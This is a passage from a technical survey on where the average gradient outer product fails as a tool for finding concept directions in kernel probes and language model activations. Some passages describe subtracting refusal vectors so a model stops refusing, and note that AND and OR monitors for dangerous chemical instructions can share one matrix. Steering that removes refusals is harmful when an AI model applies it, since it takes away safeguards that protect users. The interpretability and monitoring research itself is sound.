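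For most unrelated pairs, the output barely changed except for a jump somewhere in the middle. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. The curves were almost straight for untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models. Pairs with similar meanings behaved differently. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output changed at a fairly steady rate between the activations for a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" rising from an old book, which suggests that both lay in the same region. The regions also seem to be large, because hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign during a move that crossed only one visible boundary.

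Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found flat regions, or plateaus, in GPT-2 Small. They rotated real activations in random directions while keeping their length fixed, and the model's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found more pronounced plateaus around real activations than around artificial ones built from feature directions learned by a separate network.

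Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the feedforward blocks fixed, but fixing the attention outputs made little difference. They also measured the feedforward blocks' gradients, which were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundaries. The slopes are therefore small where the data lie and large at points the model rarely or never produces. The effect built up over many layers and was weaker when they altered a later layer, so a network AGOP computed near the output should be less affected.

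Newer models show the same pattern. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around circles in versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers moved. The square of this speed is proportional to what the point would contribute to the AGOP's energy along the direction of travel. Real activations sat in regions where the output moved slowly, which they call basins, with a fast stretch, or barrier, between one activation and another. Pairs of artificial activations usually had no barrier between them. The barrier's height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

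The basins correspond to behavior. Along a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and those from helpful answers in another. Moving just the first token of an answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Finlayson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by moving each activation to the slowest point of the neighboring basin. On general web text, this produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed steering strength and 82.4% when the best strength was chosen separately for each activation. Points that add very little gradient energy along the steering direction were therefore better destinations than those reached with a fixed strength.

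None of these experiments compared an AGOP's ranking of directions with the effects of finite changes, and the ranking could still hold if a plateau flattens all directions about equally. Plateaus may also depend on the model. Janiak and colleagues found similar regions in several other families but listed Gemma as an exception. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, with widths that vary by direction.

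### Gradients of a kernel probe at its own training points

An RFM probe avoids the model's plateaus because its gradients do not pass through the model, but it can have flat regions of its own. The Laplace kernel also raises a technical problem. For two different points, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x K_M(x,z) = -\frac{K_M(x,z)}{L}\,\frac{M(x-z)}{\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}}$$

When $x = z$, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The kernel has no gradient there because it has a cusp, a sharp peak that slopes down in every direction. The AGOP of an RFM averages gradients at the training points, each of which is the peak of its own kernel. Beaglehole and colleagues define the AGOP for a differentiable predictor and do not discuss the cusp, so any implementation needs a convention for the gradient at these points. The simplest is to leave out each point's own term, which amounts to averaging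 the slopes on either side of the peak.

A small example shows the effect of this convention. Take two training points a distance of 1 apart, with labels 0 and 1, and fit them exactly with $M$ as the identity. The average slope between them is 1, but the slopes at the points depend on the kernel's width $L$:

| Width $L$ | Slope at the point labeled 1 | Slope at the point labeled 0 |
|---|---|---|
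| 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |

With a wide kernel, the predictor is nearly straight between the points and nearly level beyond them, so averaging the slopes on the two sides gives about half the true slope. With a narrow kernel, the predictor is almost zero everywhere except for a spike at the point labeled 1. It fits both labels perfectly, but its AGOP is close to zero.

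Reweighting can repair this overall shrinkage. In Beaglehole and colleagues' algorithm, the next $M$ is the AGOP itself, with no rescaling. For $L = 0.2$, the new $M$ is about 0.0006, which brings the points so close together that the kernel is wide relative to the distances between them. The slopes in the second round are 0.44 and 0.50. But reweighting does not restore a direction that has too little energy relative to the others, because $M$ keeps the directions in the same proportions.

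Ridge regression on labels of 0 and 1 also has no sigmoid at its output to flatten large values, so a linear probe fitted this way cannot saturate. A kernel probe can, because to return 0 throughout one group of activations and 1 throughout another, it has to be nearly flat within each group and rise mostly between them. A strong ridge penalty or a wide kernel makes the fit less flat. Beaglehole and colleagues chose the width from six values between 0.2 and 1,000, and the penalty from five values, according to how well the probe predicted held-out prompts. However, two settings can predict equally well and have very different gradients. Graded labels, such as the one-to-five-star ratings the team used to find a sentiment vector, reduce saturation because the probe has to distinguish prompts within each group.

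Kernel probes can also produce small, rapid variations. If two nearly identical activations have opposite labels, a probe that fits both must be very steep between them, along whatever direction separates them. The wrong labels in Pasternak's experiments can corrupt an AGOP in this way. A stronger ridge penalty, part of Pasternak's remedy, makes these slopes gentler.

### Finite steps, paths and smoothing

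The most direct remedy is to change the input by a realistic amount and measure the effect, but the result depends on the size of the step. In the sigmoid example, moving $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.007, but moving it to −1 changes it by 1. Constantine and colleagues list the choice of step and sensitivity to noise among the main weaknesses of local perturbation methods. Finite steps also require many more evaluations. A single gradient gives the slope in every direction, but the effects of finite steps do not generally add up, so the effect of a combined step has to be measured separately. Even one step along each of the 4,096 entries of an activation, for 400 prompts, takes about 1.6 million evaluations. That may be manageable for a small probe, but it requires a lot of computation for a language model.

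Testing a few chosen directions takes much less computation, and steering experiments already do this. If a concept vector has high gradient energy only because of small, rapid variation in the output, steering with it should have little effect. But steering cannot reveal an important direction that the AGOP ranked too low, because nobody tries that direction.

Another option is to average the gradient along the straight path between two data points $a$ and $b$. If $\bar g$ is this average, then

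$$f(b) - f(a) = \bar g \cdot (b - a), \qquad \bar g = \int_0^1 \nabla f(a + t(b-a))\,dt$$

The averaged gradient therefore accounts for the whole finite change. In the sigmoid example, the average slope along $x_1$ between two points that differ in $x_1$ is 0.5, so the energy of $x_1$ for that pair is 0.25, well above the 0.01 of $x_2$. In the ripple example, the average slope along $x_2$ between two points at least 1 apart in $x_2$ is at most 0.2, so the energy of $x_2$ is at most 0.04, compared with 1 for $x_1$.

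Both corrections require averaging the gradients before taking the outer product. Averaging the outer products along the path instead would still fix the saturation, but it would leave the ripple's energy at about 12.5. However, averaging the gradients first can make slopes of opposite sign cancel, as in the method of average derivatives. With 50 points per path and one partner for each of 400 prompts, the method also needs 20,000 gradients instead of 400. The paths cross the gap between groups, where a probe has no training data and its values depend mainly on the choice of kernel. In a language model, they may pass through activations that no prompt ever produces.

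Smoothing replaces $f(x)$ with its average over small random displacements of $x$. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each entry lowers the ripple's energy from 12.5 to about 0.02. The same noise barely raises the energy of $x_1$ in the saturated sigmoid, because it rarely moves a point from $x_1 = 1$ to the steep part of the curve at zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises that energy to about 0.06, but it also shrinks a wave as broad as $\sin(3x)$ to about 1% of its height, so it can erase real structure as well as ripples.

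In high dimensions, the noise needed to cross a gap becomes very large. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 entries moves an activation by about 64 in total, but typically by only about 1 along any particular direction. The smoothed gradient would then describe the function mostly at unnatural activations. Restricting the noise to directions in which real activations vary would help. Widening the kernel or raising the ridge penalty also smooths a kernel probe without extra computation, but too much of either removes the interactions that a nonlinear probe is meant to capture.

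## Lost signs and indistinguishable interactions

Even if the predictor is accurate and its slopes reflect the effects of realistic changes, its AGOP doesn't show whether the output rises or falls along a direction, because a gradient $g$ and its negative have the same outer product: $(-g)(-g)^\top = gg^\top$.

On symmetric data, the positive and negative slopes of $x^2$ cancel when averaged. Squaring the slopes first prevents this, but it can also give different functions the same average. If the input is a standard Gaussian, $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = x^2/2$ both have an average squared slope of 1. A small increase in $x$ always raises the first function, but it lowers the second for half of all inputs.

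### Restoring a sign from the labels

The arbitrary sign of an eigenvector doesn't affect detection, as Beaglehole and colleagues note, because the predictor that combines the projections can give any of them a negative weight. Steering, however, requires the right sign. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe subtracting refusal vectors from a model's activations so that the model stops refusing requests. If the vectors had the wrong sign, subtracting them would make the model refuse more.

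Researchers set the sign by correlating the projections $v \cdot x_i$ with the labels $y_i$. The sign of that correlation is the sign of

$$\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\,(v \cdot x_i) = v \cdot \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\,x_i$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. With labels of 0 and 1, the sum on the right is a positive multiple of the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. The procedure therefore compares the eigenvector with the difference of class means, one of the simple linear concept vectors that the RFM is supposed to improve on. *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Kernelized Diffusion Maps* (2026), which uses eigenvectors for a different purpose, gives the general condition: a reference vector can fix an eigenvector's sign only if the two are not perpendicular.

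They can be perpendicular when a direction raises the concept in one context and lowers it in another. Suppose a user makes a claim and a model responds. Let $x_1$ be +1 if the response agrees with the claim and −1 if it disagrees, and let $x_2$ be +2 if the claim is true and −2 if it is false. A response is honest if it agrees with a true claim or disagrees with a false one, so $f(x) = x_1x_2/2$ is +1 for honest responses and −1 for dishonest ones. If half the responses to each kind of claim are honest, the mean squared derivative of $f$ is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0.25 with respect to $x_2$, and the top eigenvector points along $x_1$, the agreement direction.

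With equal numbers of true and false claims, agreement has no correlation with honesty. In a sample of 400 prompts, the measured correlation would typically be about 0.05 in magnitude, with a random sign. If 60% of the claims are true, the correlation is about 0.2 and the sign is reliably positive. But steering with the resulting vector makes the model agree more, which makes it less honest about the 40% of claims that are false. If only 40% of the claims were true, the same procedure would return the opposite vector.

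A simple check is to count, before squaring the gradients, how many have a positive slope along $v$. In this example 60% do, which suggests that no single sign is right. If the direction always raised the concept, 100% would. The check needs no new gradients, but it works only if the probe has learned the interaction.

Researchers can also try both signs. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) takes this approach to a related problem, in which an algorithm improves its estimate of a hidden direction by stepping along a top eigenvector. The eigenvector doesn't determine which way to step, so the algorithm chooses at random each time and repeats the whole run enough times that one is likely to succeed. In steering, if the signs are uncertain at many layers, trying every combination is impractical. Davarmanesh and colleagues steer 31 layers of the smaller Llama model, which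 would give about two billion combinations.

Aligning the vectors with one another first would help, because it would leave only one overall sign to test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this for directions that separate true from false statements in different categories. It puts the cosines between all pairs of directions into a matrix and takes the signs from that matrix's top eigenvector. These signs are unstable when the two largest eigenvalues are close. There may also be no choice of signs that makes every cosine positive. For example, three directions in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees have cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Reversing a direction flips the signs of two cosines, so the product of all three stays negative. The paper uses the share of triples with a negative product, which it calls frustration, to measure how far a set of directions is from having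 a common orientation.

### Different functions with the same matrix

Lost signs also hide how directions combine. Let $f(x) = \frac{1}{2}x^\top A x$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The gradient is $Ax$, so the population AGOP is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A x x^\top A\right] = A^2$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are positive in directions where the function curves upward and negative in directions where it curves downward, and squaring $A$ removes these signs. For $x_1x_2$, the eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 and −1. For $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, they are both 1. In both cases, $A^2$ is the identity matrix.

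In $x_1x_2$, raising $x_1$ increases the output when $x_2$ is positive and decreases it when $x_2$ is negative. In $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, the effect of $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$. The two functions' shared AGOP, the identity matrix, shows only that both variables matter. It doesn't favor these two coordinates, since every direction is one of its eigenvectors and the "top eigenvector" is whichever one the software returns. More generally, if $A$ has six nonzero eigenvalues with different absolute values, $2^6 = 64$ quadratic functions share its AGOP.

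The same thing happens with simple logical rules. Suppose $x_1$ is +1 if a request concerns a dangerous chemical and $x_2$ is +1 if it asks for step-by-step instructions, and each is otherwise −1. One monitor raises an alarm only when both are +1, and another when at least one is:

$$f_{\text{and}} = \frac{1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2}{4}, \qquad f_{\text{or}} = \frac{3 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2}{4}$$

If all four combinations are equally common, both functions have the AGOP

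$$G = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ for both monitors, and orienting it by the labels gives the same sign, even though the monitors disagree on half of the inputs.

Using the labels again can distinguish these two rules. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, 0 or −2, and the predictor that Beaglehole and colleagues train on the projections can learn whether to put its threshold above or below 0. With $x_1x_2$, a linear predictor would fail even with both projections, so the final predictor has to be nonlinear. The team tried both linear regression and another RFM for this step. On four hallucination benchmarks with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Either the projections rarely combine in complicated ways on these tasks, or the RFM did not learn how they combine.

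### Modular addition

Modular addition, the task on which Pasternak tested noisy labels, shows how little the exact entries of the matrix can matter. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) represented each number from 0 to 60 as a list of 61 entries with a single 1 marking the number. An input joins two such lists, and the predictor returns a score for each of the 61 possible remainders. The RFM fitted its training data perfectly from the first round, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100%.

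In the blocks of the learned matrix that link the first number to the second, each row is the row above shifted by one place, with entries that leave one end returning at the other. Mallinar and colleagues call these blocks circulant. The pattern formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still near zero, so the matrix showed progress that the usual measures did not detect. For multiplication, the pattern appeared after the researchers reordered the numbers so that multiplication became addition. Small neural networks trained on the same tasks also developed the pattern.

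To find out which features of the matrix mattered, Mallinar and colleagues filled one row or column of a block with random numbers and shifted it to produce the rest. They transformed the inputs with this matrix and trained an ordinary kernel predictor on them, with no reweighting. The predictor learned modular addition and multiplication, and did better than the RFMs that had learned their own matrices. So the shifted pattern was enough, and the particular numbers didn't matter.

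*The Features at Convergence Theorem* directly compares a standard RFM with the variant that uses a different update rule. Both trained on the same half of the addition table and reached 100% accuracy on the other half. Their matrices both had circulant blocks but were not the same.

The circulant pattern is a clue to how the model does the arithmetic. One way to add numbers with wraparound is to represent each as an angle on a circle and add the angles, and the Fourier multiplication algorithm does this for many frequencies at once. Circulant matrices are also naturally built from Fourier waves. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel predictor with certain circulant matrices carries out this algorithm exactly for modular subtraction, and they gave a similar argument for addition. But the proof trains on every possible pair and gives each of the 61 outputs its own matrix, whereas an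 RFM trains on some of the pairs and uses one matrix for all outputs. The proof shows that such matrices can support the algorithm, but not that every predictor with such a matrix uses it.

This task also has no single correct AGOP. Only inputs with exactly one 1 in each list have a right answer, and a predictor can behave in any way between them. Infinitely many functions therefore solve the task, as Mallinar and colleagues point out. In a simpler case, where the input is always +1 or −1, the functions $x$ and $x^3$ agree on both inputs, but their gradient energies are 1 and 9.

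### What second derivatives recover

The Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives, contains some of the missing information. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how the slope along $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ increases. For the two monitors above, the entry linking $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $+1/4$ for "both" and $-1/4$ for "at least one". With standard Gaussian inputs, the average Hessian also separates the two quadratic functions, but it misses others:

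| Function | AGOP | Average Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | energy 1 in every direction | 1 for the pair $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0 elsewhere |
| $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ | energy 1 in every direction | 1 for each variable with itself and 0 elsewhere |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | energy 1 in every direction | all zeros |
| $x_1$ | energy 1 along $x_1$ | all zeros |

The Hessian of a linear function is zero everywhere. The Hessian of $x_1x_2x_3$ is not zero, but its entries are positive as often as negative, so they cancel in the average. Squaring the entries before averaging would prevent the cancellation but would again lose their signs.

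Statisticians have estimated the average Hessian without computing any derivatives. The method of principal Hessian directions, which Li introduced in 1992, uses

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y])\,zz^\top\right]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $z$ is the input after rescaling to have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. For Gaussian inputs, this equals the average Hessian of the mean outcome. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, show that the method can find relevant directions under two weaker conditions on the inputs, and they propose an alternative that needs only one of them. Their alternative starts with the weights of a linear regression and multiplies them repeatedly by the matrix above. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, the regression finds $x_1$ and the first multiplication finds $x_2$. For $x_1x_2$ alone, the regression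 weights are zero, so the method never gets started.

The Hessian for an activation with 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct second derivatives, and calculating all of them directly for one prompt takes thousands of times as much computation as a gradient. Second derivatives are also more sensitive than gradients to small, rapid variation. For example, the ripple $0.1\sin(50x)$ has slopes of up to 5 but second derivatives of up to 250. The Laplace kernel also has a cusp, so the slope jumps at each training point and the second derivative doesn't exist there.

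Using the AGOP first and computing second derivatives only along its leading eigenvectors takes less computation. Six eigenvectors require only 21 second derivatives per prompt. For estimated directions, Cook and Li recommend the even simpler method of plotting the outcome against the data's positions along them. With one or two directions, a plot would distinguish all the quadratic and logical examples above. Neither approach can help with a direction that the AGOP failed to find.

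### Directions that change only the spread

An AGOP can also miss a direction because the predictor estimates only an average. Suppose the outcome is $Y = x_1 + x_2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the inputs. The average outcome for given inputs is $x_1$, so a perfect predictor of the average has no slope along $x_2$. The AGOP therefore misses $x_2$, however much data is available, even though $x_2$ controls how widely the outcomes spread around that average.

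Cook and Li called the part that remains visible the central mean subspace. It is the smallest set of directions that determines the average outcome, here just $x_1$. The central subspace is the smallest set that determines the outcome's whole distribution, here $x_1$ and $x_2$. The central mean subspace always lies within the central subspace, and the two coincide when the inputs affect the outcome only through its average. The result of Yuan and colleagues on smoothed gradient outer products is also about the central mean subspace.

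This limit does not apply to labels of 0 and 1, because the average of such a label is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. It can matter for graded labels, such as star ratings. If half of a product's reviews give it one star and half give it five, the average is three stars, the same as if every review gave it three. A probe that predicts the average rating may find a direction for how much people like a product, but predicting the average does not require one for how much they disagree.

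Transforming the outcome can recover the missing direction. In the noise example, the average of $Y^2$ is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so a predictor of $Y^2$ has slopes along both inputs. For star ratings, a researcher can replace each rating with five labels of 0 or 1, one for each number of stars, and average the AGOP over the five outputs. A kernel probe can fit all five labels with the same kernel matrix, so this adds little computation. A rare rating may have too few examples to fit well, though.

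For continuous outcomes, Xia's 2007 paper *A Constructive Approach to the Estimation of Dimension Reduction Directions* replaces $Y$ with a bump function that is large only when $Y$ is close to a chosen value $y$. The average of this function at a given input approximates the probability density of the outcome at $y$. Xia estimates the gradient of that average for every combination of an input and an outcome in the data, averages the outer products, and uses the result to reweight the inputs for the next round, much as an RFM does. With enough data, the leading eigenvectors span the whole central subspace. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) adapts the idea to other transformations of the outcome and to outcomes with several components.

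The method needs far more computation and data than an AGOP of the mean. With 400 prompts, it estimates 160,000 gradients instead of 400. The user also has to choose one smoothing width for the inputs and another for the outcomes. Each gradient comes from a local linear regression, which would have 4,097 unknowns and only 400 data points for a full activation. A researcher would first have to reduce the activations to a few dozen dimensions, and that step could discard the direction that controls the spread.

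## Directions that matter only in some regions

Many functions depend on different directions in different regions of the data. The AGOP averages over the whole dataset, so it combines these directions into one set and doesn't show where each one matters. This happens even if the sample covers every region well and the predictor fits all of them.

In an example from *xRFM*, the target depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. An RFM trained on all the data correctly identifies all seven coordinates as relevant, but its result doesn't show that the target depends on at most three of the six coordinates besides $x_0$ for any single input.

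A smaller version shows what happens to the eigenvectors. Let

$$f(x) = \sigma(10x_0)\,x_1 + \big(1 - \sigma(10x_0)\big)\,x_2$$

with independent standard normal inputs, so the function is close to $x_1$ when $x_0$ is positive and close to $x_2$ when it is negative. The gradient energies are about 1.3 for $x_0$ and 0.46 for each of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The top eigenvector is $x_0$, the switch itself. The second is an equal blend of $x_1$ and $x_2$, although the gradient has comparable slopes along both only in a narrow band around $x_0 = 0$. Someone who reads the second eigenvector as a concept would be naming a direction that the function almost never follows.

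### A direction that turns

The relevant direction can also change gradually. Take points on the unit circle and let $f = \sin(3\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle and the distance from the center has no effect. At each point, only the tangent direction matters. The gradient is

$$\nabla f = 3\cos(3\theta)\,(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$$

The tangent points up at the right of the circle and left at the top, so over the whole circle every direction gets the same energy:

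$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

From this matrix, two directions appear to matter everywhere, but only one does at any point. The matrix also doesn't distinguish moving around the circle from moving away from its center. The function $2.12\,r$, where $r$ is the distance from the center, is constant on the circle and its gradient always points outward, yet its AGOP is also 2.25 times the identity.

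Activations in language models form similar shapes. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days formed a closed loop in calendar order, and so did the months in a similar task.

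They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps and recorded the model's answers. Along the curve, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day. Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's answers better than straight-line distances. The correlations were 0.99 along the curve and 0.89 along straight lines for days, and 0.89 and 0.53 for months. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure when a model's predictions follow a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time the mean reached 500, while steering along the curve kept their shape. Both experiments show that a single steering direction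 can be wrong for part of a concept's range, though neither used an AGOP.

### Splitting the data

The xRFM algorithm deals with changing directions by dividing the data and fitting a separate RFM to each part:

1. Fit a kernel predictor to a random subsample, with no reweighting, and compute its AGOP.
2. Project all the data onto the top eigenvector and split them at the median.
3. Repeat both steps within each half until no part has more than a set number of samples, typically 60,000.
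4. Train a full RFM on each of these final parts, called leaves, and choose its settings using the validation data that fall in the same leaf.

To predict, the algorithm compares the new point with the threshold at each split and uses the RFM of the leaf the point reaches. In the seven-coordinate example, the first split was along $x_0$, and each of the two leaves then recovered its correct three coordinates.

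This works when the switch has more gradient energy than any other direction, as $x_0$ does in the smaller version. But adding a term $5x_3$ to that function would give $x_3$ an energy of 25. Because the slope along $x_3$ is the same in both halves after a split, every split would be along $x_3$, and each leaf would still mix the two rules.

On the circle, all directions tie at first, so the first cut is arbitrary. Suppose that the first two cuts follow the horizontal and vertical axes. If the data are 400 evenly spaced points, splitting has the following effect:

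| Part of the circle | Points | Share of gradient energy along the top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 400 | 50% |
| Half | 200 | 50% |
| Quarter | 100 | 82% |
| Eighth | 50 | 95% or 97% |

The first cut doesn't help, because the tangent still turns through every orientation within a half circle. A single direction describes the function well only after three cuts, when each part contains an eighth of the data.

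xRFM predicts very well on tables of data. On the 100 regression datasets of the TALENT benchmark, it had the lowest error of 32 methods, with an average rank of 4.70. The next best was TabPFN-v2, a neural network pretrained for tables, with 6.55. On the benchmark's 200 classification datasets, xRFM came third. It also did significantly better than the original, unsplit RFM on the regression datasets.

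Splitting probably explains little of that improvement. Only seven TALENT datasets appear to be large enough to need a split, and all seven are classification tasks. xRFM had a lower error than the original RFM on five of them. Its average error across the seven was 0.038, and the original's was 0.050, on a scale where 0 is the best of the 32 methods on each dataset and 1 is the worst. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the RFMs in xRFM's leaves also have a wider choice of kernels and the option of using only the diagonal of the AGOP.

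The leaves sometimes differ on real data. In a New York taxi tip dataset, the pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another. The fare code and a transit tax pushed the prediction in opposite directions in one leaf but not in two others. In a forest cover dataset, however, the leaves generally agreed.

When one simple rule holds everywhere, splitting can make predictions worse because each leaf learns the rule from less data. *xRFM* therefore also tests a softer version that averages the predictions of several leaves, giving a leaf more weight when the point lies well within its side of each split. With this averaging, the choice of split direction made little difference on most of the 19 largest datasets tested. Splits along single coordinates, chosen as in a random forest, did about as well as splits along the AGOP's top eigenvector. So a split model's accuracy is weak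 evidence that the eigenvector identifies a real boundary between regions.

### Weighting gradients around one point

Dividing the data into blocks works better when the relevant directions change abruptly between regions than when they change gradually. In *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026) instead compute a separate matrix around each point where they want a prediction. The EGOP, or expected gradient outer product, is the population version of the AGOP.

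Under the supervised noisy manifold hypothesis, the data lie near a smooth, possibly curved surface, and the target changes along the surface but not perpendicular to it. In symbols, $f(x) = g(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the point on the surface nearest to $x$. The circle example satisfies this hypothesis, with the circle as the surface. When the surface is flat, the relevant directions are the same everywhere and the hypothesis reduces to a multi-index model.

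The algorithm starts with a round neighborhood of the chosen point $x^*$ and changes its shape in each round. First, it gives every data point a weight that falls with distance from $x^*$:

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-(x_i - x^*)^\top M\,(x_i - x^*)\right)$$

It then samples data points according to these weights. At each one, it fits a linear regression to the surrounding data, leaving out the point itself, and takes the slopes as the gradient $g_i$. The weighted average of the outer products is the local matrix

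$$L = \sum_i w_i\, g_i g_i^\top$$

The next $M$ is a blend of this matrix and the one from the previous round, rescaled so that the neighborhood shrinks on a fixed schedule. The algorithm keeps the round whose regressions best predict the points left out of them.

Directions with little gradient energy contribute little to the new distance, so the neighborhood stays long in those directions and narrows in the others. Near the rightmost point of the circle, it becomes narrow along the tangent and long along the radius. The prediction can then average over many points that differ only in irrelevant ways. Blending the two matrices prevents the neighborhood's width from oscillating. Without blending, in a direction where the slope is zero at $x^*$ but grows farther away, a neighborhood that is too wide has a high average energy, which makes the next one too narrow and the one after that too wide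 again.

Kokot and colleagues proved how fast the error near $x^*$ falls as the sample size $n$ grows. If the surface has $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$n^{-4/(2d+5)}$$

The number of dimensions $D$ in the full space does not affect the exponent. Without such a surface, the bound is $n^{-4/(D+5)}$. For a two-dimensional surface in a 50-dimensional space, halving the first bound takes about 5 times as much data, while halving the second takes about 14,000 times as much. The main conditions are that $D$ is at least $2d$ and the first neighborhood is small. The proof also uses the exact local matrix in each round, but the algorithm has to estimate it.

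They tested a case of this size with simulations of malonaldehyde, a small molecule. Each of 10,000 configurations was a list of 50 numbers, and the task was to predict the angles of the molecule's backbone. The algorithm's mean squared error on 500 new configurations was 0.00043, compared with 0.012 for a kernel average that used round neighborhoods. On data near a helix in five dimensions, the algorithm also made much smaller errors than two-layer neural networks once the sample was reasonably large. The best ordinary network only matched the accuracy of one built to find three fixed directions, which suggests that the ordinary network had not learned how the direction turns.

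### Fewer samples and no single vector

Both methods need more data than concept extraction usually provides. xRFM usually allows up to 60,000 samples per leaf, so it would never split a set of 400 prompts. A lower limit would leave each leaf with even fewer points from which to learn interactions. Like Xia's method, the algorithm of Kokot and colleagues relies on local linear regressions, so it too could run on activations only after a large reduction in dimension. It also has to run again from the start for every new point, and its theory covers squared error but not classification.

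Computing separate AGOPs for different regions also makes the results harder to interpret. A global AGOP provides one vector per layer that a researcher can call the direction for honesty or fear. A tree with eight leaves provides eight vectors, each with an arbitrary sign, and a monitor or steering method needs a rule for choosing among them. If every point has its own matrix, there may be no short list of vectors to name.

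A researcher who wants to keep a single vector can check whether it is adequate by grouping the prompts, for example by topic, averaging the outer products of the probe's gradients within each group, and comparing the groups' top eigenvectors. This takes little computation because the gradients were already computed for the global average. If the eigenvectors agree, the global vector is a fair summary. The gradients should come from the first round of an RFM, before any reweighting, because reweighting tilts all later gradients toward the directions that were strongest overall and makes the groups look more alike than they are.

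### Changing the strength but keeping the direction

In language models, one alternative is to keep a fixed vector and change how much of it to add. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, extract the usual RFM concept vector $d$ at each block of the model. A block is one of the repeated units that make up the network. They then replace each activation $h$ with

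$$h + (c \cdot h + b)\,d$$

The term in brackets is the steering strength, which now depends on the activation. The vector $c$ and the number $b$ are learned separately for each block from ten examples of prompts with the desired responses, while the language model stays unchanged. Ordinary steering uses one strength for all blocks and inputs, which the researchers chose by trying many values.

They compared the two on 11 tasks, including translation, positive sentiment, step-by-step arithmetic and refusing toxic requests, with 50 test prompts per task. They also replaced the RFM vectors with random ones. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

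| Model | RFM vector, fixed strength | RFM vector, contextual strength | Random vector, fixed strength | Random vector, contextual strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |

With the same RFM vectors, contextual strength did better than a fixed strength on every model, though the gain depended on the task. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on arithmetic word problems and from 43% to 65% on translation, but it hardly changed for sentiment and fell slightly for ornate vocabulary. A vector that steers poorly at a fixed strength may therefore still be useful.

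The steering strength can also change sign. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy in one structured output. Contextual steering, using one sentiment vector per block, made the first version negative and the second positive while leaving the copy almost unchanged. A fixed strength could not do this, because it has the same sign throughout the output.

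These results are mainly about adjusting strength, which is enough if the gradient always lies along one direction and only its size or sign varies, but not if the gradient turns. At the rightmost point of the circle, for example, a small horizontal step has almost no effect on $\sin(3\theta)$, whether it goes left or right. The experiments did not compare a fixed vector with one that changes between inputs, so they do not show whether changing the direction would have helped further.

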